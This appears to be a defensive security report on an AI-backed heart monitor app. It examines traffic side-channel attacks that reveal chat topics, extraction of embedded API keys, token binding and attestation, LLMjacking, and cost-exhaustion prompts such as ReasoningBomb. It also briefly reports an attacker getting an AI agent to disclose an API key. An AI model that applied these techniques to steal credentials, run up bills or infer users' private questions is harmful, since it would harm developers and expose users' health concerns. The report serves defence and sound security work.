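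McDonald and Bar Or write that their classifiers scored above 98 per cent on 17 of the 28 models, but their results table shows 12 models above 98 and 17 above 97. Packet sizes mattered most. For Mistral Large, the best classifier scored 100 per cent from sizes alone and 64 per cent from timing alone. Google's Gemini models leaked less, with classifier scores of 82 to 84 per cent, as did two Amazon Nova models, with scores of 71 and 78 per cent.

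### What happens when the topic is rare

In this test nearly half the conversations were about money laundering. An internet provider watching a popular chatbot would find very few. If there are *N* unrelated conversations for each one on the target topic, then

precision = recall / (recall + *N* × false-positive rate)

where the false-positive rate is the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier wrongly flags. Take a classifier that catches 20 per cent of the target conversations and wrongly flags one unrelated conversation in 1,000. With *N* = 10,000, its precision is 0.2 / (0.2 + 10), or about 2 per cent. Ninety-eight of every hundred people it flags have asked about something else.

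McDonald and Bar Or made this projection with the same *N* and reported 100 per cent precision for 17 models, at a recall of 5 to 20 per cent. The formula gives 100 per cent only if the false-positive rate is zero, so the result depends on how many unrelated conversations the classifier was tested on without a false positive. The paper does not state that number, but its other figures imply it. For four models, precision drops to 10.5 per cent when the classifier has to catch half of the target conversations. That precision implies a false-positive rate of about one in 2,340, which matches one false positive in a fifth of the 11,716 unrelated questions. The table of projections has no value between 10.5 and 100 per cent because one false positive causes the whole drop.

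Zero false alarms in about 2,340 attempts does not show that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.13 per cent. At 20 per cent recall, that would mean 12.8 false alarms for every 0.2 correct detections, a precision of 1.5 per cent. The test result is therefore consistent with any precision from 1.5 to 100 per cent. To support a claim of even 90 per cent precision, the researchers would have needed to test about 1.35 million unrelated conversations without a false alarm.

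McDonald and Bar Or warn that the projection extrapolates from limited data. Microsoft, their employer, repeats the caveat in its account of the work but still concludes that a government agency or internet provider could "reliably identify" people asking about a sensitive topic. The published test does not establish this, though it may turn out to be true, especially since the attack on one model kept improving as the researchers collected more data, up to 121,111 recordings.

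This arithmetic protects the monitor's users less, because everyone who contacts its backend is asking about heart health. Suppose their questions fall into 21 equally common topics, one of which is missed doses. *N* is then 20, and the share of the classifier's flags that are correct rises from 2 per cent to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.02), or 91 per cent. The classifier would probably make more mistakes than this, because answers about heart medication resemble one another more than they resemble answers about rainbows or job interviews. But even with ten times as many false positives, half of its flags would be correct.

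### Attacks on specialised apps

*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could identify the topic of a conversation from its encrypted traffic. In the paper's medical app, each prompt described a patient's symptoms and the model chose the most likely disease from a list. The attacker sent the app thousands of prompts as an ordinary customer and recorded the traffic. A classifier trained on the recordings then sorted other users' conversations into ten topics. It was right 98 per cent of the time for DeepSeek's own chatbot, 92 per cent for a chatbot built on GPT-4o and 73 per cent for direct calls to GPT-4o.

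The two GPT-4o results differ because OpenAI's interface usually put two tokens in each packet, which hid their individual lengths. The chatbot's server then passed the tokens on to the user one at a time, which exposed the lengths again. Padding is lost in the same way, because it protects only the connection between the provider and the backend. This matters for the monitor because a developer who uses a backend to keep the API key off the phone loses the provider's protection on the connection that the hotel guest can watch, unless the backend adds its own.

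Zhang and colleagues also tried to recover whole conversations. Their system finds recorded conversations with similar traffic, then uses a local language model to generate an answer whose tokens fit the observed lengths. A second model generates a likely question from that answer. The system sends this question to the app, compares the new traffic with the victim's and repeats the process up to three times. Attacking 1,200 conversations took about $55 in fees and 150 hours of computing on graphics processors.

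The reported 95 per cent success rate includes any reconstruction at least 50 per cent similar to the original. The medical questions followed a template, so the recorded questions the system started from already scored 94 per cent for similarity of meaning, and the full attack raised that to 96 per cent at best. Legal questions had no such template, and similarity rose from 47 per cent to between 54 and 58. The recovered answers are stronger evidence, because character-by-character similarity rose from 32 to 85 per cent for the medical chatbot built on GPT-4o. An attacker would probably struggle to recover the exact words "I forgot my tablet yesterday", but might recover enough of the reply to work out roughly what the user said.

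*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) is a later benchmark that covers broader categories. It recorded 60,000 interactions by sending each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten models. It reports 97.7 per cent accuracy in identifying the model and 76.7 per cent in identifying the prompt's category, such as summarisation, code generation or mathematical reasoning. In its detailed experiments, which tested the classifiers on prompts they had not seen, accuracy was 95.7 and 67.4 per cent. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time for the model and 17 per cent for the category.

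The test conditions favour the attacker. The classifier chose from a closed list that always contained the right answer, while a real observer would also encounter models and tasks that are not on the list. All ten models, each with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, ran on the researchers' own server, without the changing load of a commercial service. With only ten prompts in each category, the test also covered little of the variety in real questions.

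The classifier almost always distinguished a 14-billion-parameter model from a version of the same model with further training in science, so the monitor's fine-tuned model may also have a recognisable pattern of its own. The size of the request alone was enough to identify the prompt's category 52 per cent of the time. The monitor's request includes a week of readings, but if those always take up the same number of bytes, an observer can subtract that number and estimate the length of the question.

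### Padding, batching, dummy packets and waiting

A provider can pad each message with random characters, batch several tokens together or send dummy packets that contain no text. McDonald and Bar Or measured all three defences on GPT-4o mini, where they worked less well than on most models. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve.

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Cost |
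|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra bytes in every message |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in small jumps |
| Dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Padding is the most widely adopted defence. *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes how Cloudflare, a large network and hosting company, patched its AI products after Weiss and colleagues reported the token-length attack. OpenAI and xAI deployed protections against Whisper Leak in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure add a field of random text whose length varies, and Mistral added a field with a similar effect. Other providers declined to make changes or had not replied by November 2025.

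Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical. That is reasonable for a rare topic among millions of chats, where a small rise in false positives greatly reduces the attacker's precision. Nobody has shown that it holds for a service with only a few topics. Padding also leaves timing exposed, and how much timing reveals depends on the model. In Zhang and colleagues' medical test, the number of tokens in each burst gave 11 per cent accuracy for GPT-4o, about the same as guessing, but 73 per cent for DeepSeek. The monitor's developer would have to measure this for the model in use.

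Sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the models that McDonald and Bar Or tested. At 50 tokens a second, this delays the first token in each batch by less than a tenth of a second. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already grouped tokens, probably for efficiency. Grouping alone did not protect Alibaba's Qwen models, which averaged 4.4 tokens per message. The attack still scored 99 per cent against them.

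Dummy packets work only in large numbers. Zhang and colleagues simulated them by inserting copies of real packets at random points. Adding up to 20 per cent more packets reduced the attack's accuracy by only 2 per cent on average, though accuracy on one medical test fell much further. Doubling the number of packets reduced accuracy to between 12 and 39 per cent.

*Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) cites a review of nine defences for website traffic, most of which failed against newer attacks, and argues that attackers switch to whichever feature a single defence leaves exposed. Sending data at a fixed rate can in theory remove the differences attackers rely on, but it more than doubles the bandwidth. That overhead is large for a website full of images but would be negligible for the monitor's answer, which is a few kilobytes of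 text.

Switching streaming off removes the sequence of sizes and delays, but an observer still sees the size of the request, the size of the answer and the time between them. None of these studies measured the effect directly, but results from Pouryousef and colleagues provide a rough guide. The total volume of the response identified the model 23 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the sizes of its bursts. Volume alone identified the prompt's category 37 per cent of the time. The time taken can also indicate the answer's length, since longer answers take longer to generate.

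The backend can hide most of what remains by waiting for the complete answer and padding it to a fixed size, such as the next multiple of four kilobytes. The user then waits a few seconds before seeing any text, which is acceptable for a paragraph about blood-pressure tablets, and the backend can check the whole answer before anyone reads it. A service that writes long replies might instead stream them in large, equally sized batches at regular intervals.

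Zhang and colleagues note that most apps cannot easily add padding, because they rely on standard message formats and ready-made chat interfaces. The monitor's developer writes both the app and the backend, so they can have the backend add a padding field that the app discards. TLS 1.3 can also pad a record before encrypting it, but the application decides how much padding to add. The app should also pad its requests to hide the length of the question.

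### What the server's name gives away

Before analysing a conversation, an observer has to find it among the phone's other traffic, which Carlini and Nasr did by filtering for the provider's IP address and port. For a general assistant, the address reveals only that somebody uses a chatbot, whereas the name of the monitor's backend suggests a heart-health service. Connection times also give clues, since a connection at seven every morning looks like a routine reading, while several in a row at three in the morning suggest that something alarmed the user.

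The phone normally reveals the backend's name twice, first when it asks a DNS server for the address and again when it opens the TLS connection. Encrypted DNS hides the lookup from the hotel guest and the network operator, but not from whoever runs the DNS server. On its own it gives little protection, because the guest and the operator can still read the name when the TLS connection opens.

Encrypted Client Hello closes that second gap. The phone obtains a public key, usually through DNS, and uses it to encrypt the backend's name in the opening message. The visible part of the message contains a substitute name, typically one the hosting company uses for many customers. The app's own networking software has to support Encrypted Client Hello, because support in the phone's browser doesn't cover other apps.

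Neither encrypted DNS nor Encrypted Client Hello hides the IP address. If the backend has its own address, an observer can buy a monitor, see where it connects and watch for other devices that contact the same address. The observer can use the same method to learn what a neutral domain name belongs to, though such a name costs nothing and may keep a casual observer from noticing. The developer can hide the service better by placing the backend behind a hosting company that serves thousands of unrelated sites from the same addresses. If both the DNS lookup and the opening message are encrypted, the observer then learns which hosting company the phone contacted, but not which service. A distinctive traffic pattern, such as a week of readings followed by a streamed answer, could still point to the monitor.

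Users can also hide the address with a VPN, which Microsoft suggests for people worried about these attacks. The VPN sends all the phone's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to its own server, so the hotel guest sees only that server's address. The VPN's operator, however, can now see which service the phone contacts. The tunnel also does not necessarily disguise the sizes and timing of a streamed answer. It mixes the answer's packets with the phone's other traffic, but there may be very little of that late in the evening.

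## Keys, tokens and proof that a request comes from a genuine app

The monitor's owner controls one end of the encrypted connection and can therefore recover any API key that the developer ships with the app. Anyone else who downloads the app can also recover the key, even without a monitor.

### Why an app cannot keep an API key secret

A request that uses an API key must contain the key itself, so an app that calls the model provider directly must have the complete, readable key in the phone's memory when it builds the request. Hiding the key in the installed files slows a curious owner down but doesn't keep the key out of memory.

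Android apps are the easiest to search for keys. An app arrives as an APK, a zip archive of compiled code and resources, and free tools can make the code readable again. *Evaluating Large Language Models in detecting Secrets in Android Apps* (Alecci, Samhi et al., 2025) points to a file called strings.xml, which holds fixed text such as button labels and sometimes keys that developers have left there. Apple encrypts the code of iPhone apps, so an owner has to jailbreak the phone, or remove its built-in restrictions, before reading it. But the app still has to send the key in a request, where an owner who has installed a root certificate can usually read it.

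Some developers encode or encrypt a key, but the app then has to contain the instructions for reversing this. Alecci and colleagues found a Google key that a developer had written in Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. An earlier tool, which searched for text beginning with "AIza" as Google's keys do, had missed it, but a language model recognised the encoded string as a key. Fetching the key from a server at launch doesn't hide it either, because the key then appears in the traffic.

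Phones can protect private signing keys much better than API keys. Most recent phones contain secure hardware that creates a private key and signs data with it, without ever releasing the key to the app. Model providers' API keys don't use such signatures, but a developer's own backend can require them from its clients.

### How often iPhone apps give away model access

Gao and colleagues searched the US App Store in October 2025 and found 5,619 apps that appeared to use language models. They drew a random sample of 1,092, and six students tried each one on an iPhone. The students excluded apps that would not run, required payment or had no language-model feature they could use, which left 444.

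For each remaining app, a tester typed a standard prompt on a phone that had the researchers' root certificate, and a program recorded the request. If an app ignored the phone's proxy settings, the researchers rerouted all the phone's traffic through a VPN. They then resent each captured request from a laptop, changing only the message. An app counted as exploitable if the server returned a valid response.

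The replay worked for 282 apps, or 64 per cent:

- 54 apps sent a plain API key to the provider. OpenAI had issued 42 of these keys and Google seven. In 28 of the apps, the same request also revealed the system prompt.
- 92 apps used a backend that answered anyone, with no key, token or login. One such backend took the model name, the system prompt and a length limit from the caller, then charged the answer to the developer's OpenAI account.
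- 136 apps used a backend that required a token, and the tester's token also worked from the laptop.

The true number may be higher, because the researchers could not read the traffic of 85 apps by any method they tried. The VPN worked on 48 of the 59 apps whose only protection was to ignore the proxy settings, but the researchers got past only three of the 43 apps that combined several measures.

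The paper also reports leaks in seven of 15 health and fitness apps and in none of ten medical apps. The medical result is weak reassurance for the monitor's developer, because the category totals cannot be limited to the 444 tested apps. The productivity category alone has 355 apps and 142 leaks, which would leave 89 apps to account for the other 140 leaks. The totals probably come from the sample of 1,092, so some of the ten medical apps may never have been tested.

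### Whether a user's own token counts as a leak

Gao and colleagues describe all 282 apps as exposing credentials in network traffic. The researchers could read this traffic only because they had changed the settings on their own phones, so their result does not show that a stranger on the same wifi could collect the credentials. A plain key or an open backend is still exposed, because a stranger can install the app on their own phone and read its traffic the same way. Whatever they find will work for as long as the developer leaves it in place.

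A token is different because the backend issued it to the tester for the tester's own use, so extracting it is hardly a leak. On most websites, anyone who has logged in can similarly copy the session cookie from their browser into a script. A script does, however, let the owner send any text at any hour, much faster than a person can type.

How much the developer loses depends on the backend. If it limits each account's usage and supplies the system prompt itself, a script gets little more than the owner could get by typing. If the app creates anonymous accounts automatically, a script may be able to open a new one whenever it reaches a limit. If every copy of the app contains the same token, that token is effectively an API key. The paper does not report how many of the 136 apps fall into each group.

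A more cautious count would include only the 146 apps that had a plain key or an open backend (33 per cent of the 444) and the 30 apps whose tokens still worked three months later. Together they make up 40 per cent of the apps, which is still a high rate for a flaw that lets outsiders spend the developer's money.

### What developers fixed in three months

Gao and colleagues reported the flaws to all 282 developers and replayed the original requests after 90 days. The abstract gives 28 per cent as fixed and 72 per cent as still exploitable, but the paper's table does not support the 72 per cent figure.

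| Result after 90 days | Plain keys and open backends | Tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request still worked | 36 | 30 | 66 |
| Server refused the credential or the caller | 27 | 51 | 78 |
| Server reported too many requests | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Server unreachable | 47 | 36 | 83 |
| Other server error | 27 | 19 | 46 |
| Total | 146 | 136 | 282 |

The test confirmed that 66 of the 282 apps, or 23 per cent, were still exploitable. The abstract's figure of 72 per cent counts every app that did not return a clear refusal, including 83 whose servers no longer responded. Some of the apps that returned errors may have been exploitable in another way, but the test did not show this.

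The number of repairs is also uncertain. Of the 78 refusals, 51 involved tokens that the researchers had captured months earlier. Those tokens may simply have expired, and a fresh one might still have worked from the laptop. The other 27 are clear repairs, in which 15 developers revoked their keys and 12 added authentication to an open backend.

Of the 36 keys and open backends that still worked, 31 were open backends, possibly because closing a backend is harder than replacing a key. Copies of the app already on people's phones send no credential, so they stop working as soon as the backend requires one.

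Of the 30 surviving tokens, 13 were fixed strings with no expiry mechanism, and five were JWTs without an expiry date. Six had lifetimes of at least 100 days, including one from an app with over 100,000 ratings that was valid until 2125. Another five had expired, but their servers still accepted them, including a one-hour token used 128 days after it expired. The last was an ordinary user session.

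Eric Gao, the undergraduate who led the study, blames the rush to add AI. *Developers beware* (Roberts, 2026) quotes him as saying that developers "don't have security in mind". That may be a fair criticism of developers who left a backend open to everyone, but many of the Android developers who put Google keys in their apps were following Google's instructions.

### Keys inside Android apps

Alecci and colleagues searched 5,000 apps newly collected from Google Play and found embedded secrets in 2,124 of them, or 42.5 per cent. They define a secret broadly, as anything an app uses to authenticate itself to a cloud service, including client IDs. They also checked extra finds from an older set of apps against known formats. Of the 1,576 items confirmed this way, 1,072 were Google sign-in credentials, which in a mobile app often only identify the app. The searches also found OpenAI keys, which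 are clearly secret.

Apps that advertise AI features look even worse. According to SC Media's *Android AI apps expose millions of files due to hardcoded secrets*, Cybernews researchers found at least one embedded secret in 72 per cent of them, with an average of 5.1 per app. Over 81 per cent of these secrets related to Google Cloud, and some gave access to storage holding users' files. These counts, too, probably include many identifiers that are harmless on their own.

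However, a harmless identifier can later become a secret. For more than a decade, Google told developers that the keys for services such as Maps were safe to publish, because they only identified the project to bill. Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that if anyone on the team enabled the Gemini API in the same project, every unrestricted key in that project could also call Gemini, and Google sent no warning. If the monitor's app includes an unrestricted Maps key to show nearby pharmacies, and a colleague tries out Gemini in the same project, anyone who unpacks the app could use that key to call Gemini and charge it to the project.

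Leon found 2,863 such keys on public websites. Google had published one of them on a product page by February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Google first classified the behaviour as intended, but accepted the report as a bug about a week later, after seeing examples from its own sites.

Estimates of how many apps expose AI access vary greatly with what the researchers counted. Quokka's *Hundreds of Thousands of Mobile Apps May Now Be Exposing AI Access* found Google keys of some kind in 39.5 per cent of 250,000 Android apps. CloudSEK's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Top Android Apps Now Expose Gemini AI* tested the keys in the 10,000 most-installed apps and found that only 32, in 22 apps, gave access to Gemini. That is about one app in 450, so the title of Quokka's article probably overstates the danger. But those 22 apps together had over 500 million installations. A key from the language-learning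 app ELSA Speak also returned a list of audio files, apparently recordings of users' speech, while the other 31 keys returned no files.

Gemini stopped accepting unrestricted keys on June 19, 2026, according to Google. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) adds that Google planned to reject all keys of the old type by September. The new keys work only with Gemini by default, so a key made for Maps should no longer gain access to Gemini unnoticed. But a developer who puts a new Gemini key in an app still exposes it. Google, like OpenAI, tells developers to call the API from a backend.

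Criminals search for these keys on a similar scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. The operator used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million different Android packages from several app stores, decompile them and scan the code for secrets with a free tool. The system tested each secret and posted the working ones to a Telegram group, sorted into more than 100 types. A second system collected access tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub. The two systems provided the initial access for most of the confirmed breaches linked to this operator.

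Anthropic does not report how many of the secrets opened a language model. The scan still shows that a small app cannot rely on being overlooked, because a scanner can find the key in a blood-pressure monitor's app without any information about the device.

### What Oversecured found in companion apps

The security company Oversecured examined independent companion and chatbot apps on Google Play in *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026). One productivity chatbot's code contained both an OpenAI key and a private key for Google Cloud. The Google key gave access to a project that the developer used for invoicing. A stolen model key mostly costs the developer money, but a stolen cloud key can expose whatever else the developer keeps in the same account.

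Another app let any app on the phone load its own web page and script into the chat screen, a flaw that moving keys to a backend would not fix. A malicious app could then read the conversation, insert false messages or ask for personal details on a screen the user trusted. Oversecured also found authentication tokens embedded in a third app. It found that several chatbots failed to check web addresses properly and could redirect users to an attacker's site. Oversecured did not name the apps because the flaws were still open in March 2026.

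Oversecured calls many of these products wrappers, because they add an interface and a payment system to another company's model. Every flaw it found was in the part the app's developer wrote. The monitor's app is also a wrapper, even though its developer fine-tuned the model, so the developer has to avoid the same flaws.

### From a hidden key to a token tied to one phone

The developer should move API access to the backend with a new key and then revoke the old one, because anyone may have copied it from an earlier version of the app. Google recommends putting the new key into use before disabling the leaked one, so that the service keeps running. With a phone app, the switch can take weeks because users have to install the update. In the meantime, the developer can require the update when the app opens and keep a low spending limit on the old key. Restricting the key to a named app or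 website is a weaker measure, because a script can often send the same name.

The backend must then identify the caller. A login ties requests to an account, so the backend can count that account's usage and block it. Anonymous accounts are less useful for this if a script can create thousands of them. The monitor's developer could print a random activation code inside each box and allow one account, or a few for a family, per code. A serial number would be a bad substitute because anyone who sees one may be able to guess the next.

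After login, the backend issues a short-lived access token. In a common type of JWT, the backend uses a secret key to calculate a code over the token's contents. The phone's owner can read the contents, including the expiry time, but any change makes the code wrong. The backend should accept a token only if

code is correct, issuer and audience are as expected, and current time < expiry time

The audience is the service for which the issuer created the token. The expiry time has no effect unless the server compares it with the clock. A developer can test whether the server does this by saving a token, waiting for it to expire and sending it again.

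A ten-minute lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen access token. So that the user doesn't have to log in every ten minutes, the app also holds a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it sends only to the login service. The service can replace the refresh token at each use. If an old one is used again, two parties hold copies, and the service can end the session. These measures don't stop the device's owner from copying the refresh token into a script and using it to keep obtaining new access tokens.

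Binding the access token to a key makes copying the token much less useful. The phone's secure hardware creates a key pair, and the backend writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. The app must sign each request with the private key. Someone who copies the token to a laptop cannot use it there, because the private key is still in the phone. DPoP, an IETF standard, defines one way to bind a token to a key.

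But a script can create a key pair too. If the owner first logs in through a script on a laptop, the backend will bind the token to the laptop's key. Binding shows only that the same key is used throughout, so the backend also needs evidence about the software that holds the key.

### One attested request, step by step

Attestation gives the backend evidence that a request comes from a genuine app. When the user first opens the monitor's app on an iPhone, the phone's secure hardware creates a key pair. The app then gets a signed statement from Apple's App Attest service that the key belongs to a genuine Apple device and to this app. The backend checks Apple's signature and the app's identity, then stores the public key with the user's account. On Android, Google's Play Integrity service instead issues a signed verdict on the app and the phone, which the backend can combine with a key that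 the phone's hardware protects.

Later, the user types the question about the missed tablet:

1. **Challenge.** The app asks for a token. The backend replies with a long random number that it has never used before and will accept once, within the next minute.
2. **Signature.** The phone's secure hardware signs the challenge together with the app's request for a token.
3. **Server check.** The backend verifies the signature with the stored public key. It also confirms that it issued this challenge and that nobody has used it yet.
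4. **Token.** The backend marks the challenge as used and issues a ten-minute token bound to the phone's key.
5. **Question.** The app sends the question and the readings with the token and a fresh signature. The backend checks both before it calls the model.

The signature in the last step is

*s* = Sign(private key, Hash(address, time, request number, token, question and readings))

where Hash reduces all the data to a short fingerprint and the request number is different every time. DPoP does not cover the question by default, so the developer has to add that part. Without it, someone who intercepts the request could keep the signature and replace the text.

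Suppose the owner now repeats the iPhone study's test. The owner can still read the request, but replaying it fails:

| What the owner sends from a laptop | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| The recorded request for a token | At the server check, because the challenge is already used |
| The recorded question, unchanged | At the last step, because the request number is already used |
| The recorded token with a new question | At the last step, because the old signature does not match and the laptop cannot make a new one |
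| A key pair created on the laptop | At first registration, because Apple has not vouched for it |

The backend needs to store challenges and request numbers only until they expire. Signing a request takes the phone a fraction of a second.

Google has started to require attestation for Firebase AI Logic, a widely available service that lets apps use Gemini through Google's servers without the developer running a backend. According to Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026), Google set November 2, 2026 as the date for rejecting calls without valid attestation, and developers could postpone this until January 21, 2027 at the latest. The rule also covers apps already installed, so a user who has not updated gets an error instead of an answer. The monitor's developer would therefore need to release a version that supports attestation well before turning enforcement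 on.

### What attestation cannot establish

Attestation is weaker on a phone whose owner has taken full control of the operating system (called rooting on Android). Play Integrity can often detect this, but people have imitated approved phones with attestation keys leaked from other devices. App Attest cannot reliably identify an iPhone with a modified operating system. Even if the private key stays in the hardware, an owner who controls the running app can change the question just before the hardware signs it. The backend itself must therefore set the system prompt and choose the model.

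Attackers can also automate the genuine app without modifying it. A program that types questions into the app on an ordinary phone passes every check, because both the app and the phone are genuine. Attestation does make large-scale use more expensive. Someone who wants to ask 50,000 questions a day would need only one script if the backend were open, but 1,000 phones and 1,000 activation codes if it allowed 50 questions a day from each phone and account.

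Some honest users have no access to these services. Many Android phones in China come without Google's software, some people install versions of Android that omit it, and older phones may lack the necessary hardware. Apple's and Google's services can also fail temporarily. Refusing all these users is a poor choice for an app that people consult about their medication. The backend could instead require only a login from them and set a lower daily limit. Attackers will use that route too, so it needs its own overall limit.

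Attestation of the phone provides no evidence about the cuff's readings, which arrive over Bluetooth. The owner can send the app false readings from another device. The cuff could sign its readings, but it would need somewhere safe to keep a key.

Cheap hardware often has no secure place to store a key. A small processor may keep it in ordinary memory, where someone who opens the device can read it through the factory's test connections. If every unit has the same key, that person can impersonate all of them. If the monitor's developer later sold a version that connected to wifi by itself, each unit would need its own key, preferably in a secure chip, and the factory should disable the test connections before shipping. Without the chip, an attacker could still copy the key from one unit, but the backend would limit that key to one household's normal use and could block it without affecting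 other customers.

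## Stolen model access and runaway bills

A model provider bills the owner of an API key for every request made with the key, whoever sends it. Someone who finds the monitor's key in an old version of its app can use the model at the developer's expense or sell access to others. The security company Sysdig named this kind of theft LLMjacking in 2024. An attacker can also run up the bill without stealing anything, by sending unusually expensive requests through an ordinary account, which is called cost exhaustion. The two attacks need different controls, because a thief with the key sends requests directly to the provider and bypasses the developer's backend.

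### From a stolen key to a subscription

Thieves collect keys from apps, public code repositories, phishing pages and malicious software packages. Many instead break into a company's cloud account, where they can create their own keys. Stolen or exposed cloud credentials were the most common way in, according to *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (The Hacker News, 2026). The article covers *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), a November report by Google's threat intelligence group and its incident-response business, Mandiant. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes several incidents in which the victim had never switched on the AI service that the thieves used, so a company can receive a large bill for models it does not use.

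The thief then checks whether the key works. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) explains that some thieves request a one-token answer, which costs almost nothing and stays below the alert threshold. Others also test which models they can reach. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a campaign in which attackers scanned the internet for exposed AI services, checked the quality of their answers and resold access through a marketplace. Pillar Security captured 35,000 attack sessions in about five weeks.

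Resellers pool the working keys behind a gateway, which spreads customers' requests across them and replaces any that stop working. Google calls these gateways "LLM Mixers". Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls similar services "transfer stations" and found that many run on the same few open-source programs, which rotate the keys, choose the models and bill the customers. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that some criminals now specialise in breaking in and others in resale.

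One reseller in Google's report offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, when a legitimate plan typically costs $100 to $250. It could charge so little only because it passed almost $1 million in model costs to a single victim. The reseller would have needed nearly 17,000 monthly subscriptions to cover that bill itself.

Many buyers are developers looking for a bargain. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that others live in countries where the providers do not sell access, and that official terms forbid reselling keys. But a low price does not prove theft. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays, half of them cheaper than the official services, and could not tell where any of them got their access. Seven of the ten cheaper relays gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's, as did two of the other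 ten. Five relays reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests, and at least one charged for the extra tokens. If the monitor's developer bought access from a relay that used stolen keys, the service could stop without warning when the real owner revoked them.

### How large the losses get

Google found fraudulent charges "exceeding $100,000 USD in a single day" and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations, according to The Hacker News. Duggan points out that Google does not say how many victims it counted. The figures therefore show how large the losses can be, but not how large they usually are.

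Duggan blames the $60 reseller for both the bill of almost $1 million and a burst of more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. If those calls caused the whole bill, they cost about $2 each, which would require very long requests or expensive models. Some of the charges may have come from other days. Unit 42 also reports nearly $1 million in charges, after thieves connected exposed credentials to a transfer station within minutes. Neither company names its victims, so the two reports may describe some of the same incidents.

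Thieves can send requests very quickly. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a May 2026 case investigated by the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second, before the cloud service slowed the requests down. Many of them seemed to come from a reseller's customers.

Small companies are also at risk. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that a Mexican developer who normally paid about $180 a month received a bill for $82,314 after roughly two days of unauthorised use. Google had not reduced the bill when the article appeared in March. Unit 42 says victims have very little chance of recovering such charges.

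A theft can also continue for weeks. In March, an attacker stole a key from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, through a researcher's web app whose login check had silently failed. The attacker asked an AI agent in the app to reveal the key, then used about $600,000 of model credits, which METR had received free, over three weeks (METR, 2026). METR's staff were used to heavy usage and spurious error messages, so neither seemed suspicious. The provider offered no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

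### Expensive requests through an ordinary account

Providers charge for input and output tokens, and output tokens usually cost more. An attacker with a normal login can therefore make a request more expensive by sending a long input or by causing the model to produce a long answer or prolonged reasoning. Reasoning is text that some models generate to work through a problem before they answer. Providers generally bill it as output, even if the user never sees it.

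Long inputs become more expensive as a conversation continues, because the backend sends the earlier messages again with each new one. If every turn adds *k* tokens, the total input after *n* turns is

*k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2

Fifty turns of 2,000 tokens each add 100,000 tokens of new text, but the developer pays for 2.55 million because each request resends all the earlier turns. Discounts for text that the provider has cached can reduce the bill. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) examines the same problem in AI agents that call other software, where one long result from a tool can add to the cost of every later turn. The paper found few safeguards in the code it scanned. The monitor's backend can avoid most of this cost by limiting the length of each message and dropping or summarising old ones.

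Some methods of producing long answers work only under favourable conditions. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that the Engorgio method made open-source models' answers 2 to 13 times longer when the attacker had access to the models' internals. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent Engorgio's prompts to ten models without using the models' internals. The answers averaged at most 731 tokens, fewer than the same models generated for short factual questions.

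Liu and colleagues had more success by training a language model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles that keep other models reasoning for a long time. The shortest set of puzzles averaged 60 tokens per prompt. The table shows how many tokens the models generated in response, including reasoning tokens.

| Prompts | Claude 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
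| Short factual questions | 401 | 1,232 | 781 | 1,158 |
| Competition mathematics | 9,591 | 2,222 | 11,534 | 11,926 |
| ReasoningBomb, shortest prompts | 19,015 | 9,746 | 20,930 | 17,096 |

On average, the models generated about 15 times as many tokens for the attack prompts as for the factual questions. The paper's headline figure is lower, at six to seven times, because it also counts a set of harder questions as normal use. Ordinary competition problems led to 70 per cent as many tokens as the attack, so a student who used the monitor's app for mathematics homework could cost the developer nearly as much as an attacker. The two non-reasoning models tested generated fewer than 4,000 tokens each, which suggests that the developer could avoid much of the risk by choosing such a model.

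Two input filters together flagged only 0.2 per cent of the attack prompts, and adding a check on the start of each answer raised this to 1.6 per cent. The monitor could block more of these prompts by refusing questions unrelated to heart health. Liu and colleagues did not test that defence, and an attacker might get around it by writing the puzzle about blood-pressure readings.

### What the monitor's developer would pay

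The developer's bill is

requests × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

OpenAI's list price for GPT-4o, an older general model, is $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Suppose the monitor's model costs the same. An ordinary question, with the system prompt and a week of readings, takes 1,500 input tokens and gets an answer of 300 tokens. It costs

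1,500 × $0.0000025 + 300 × $0.00001 = $0.00675

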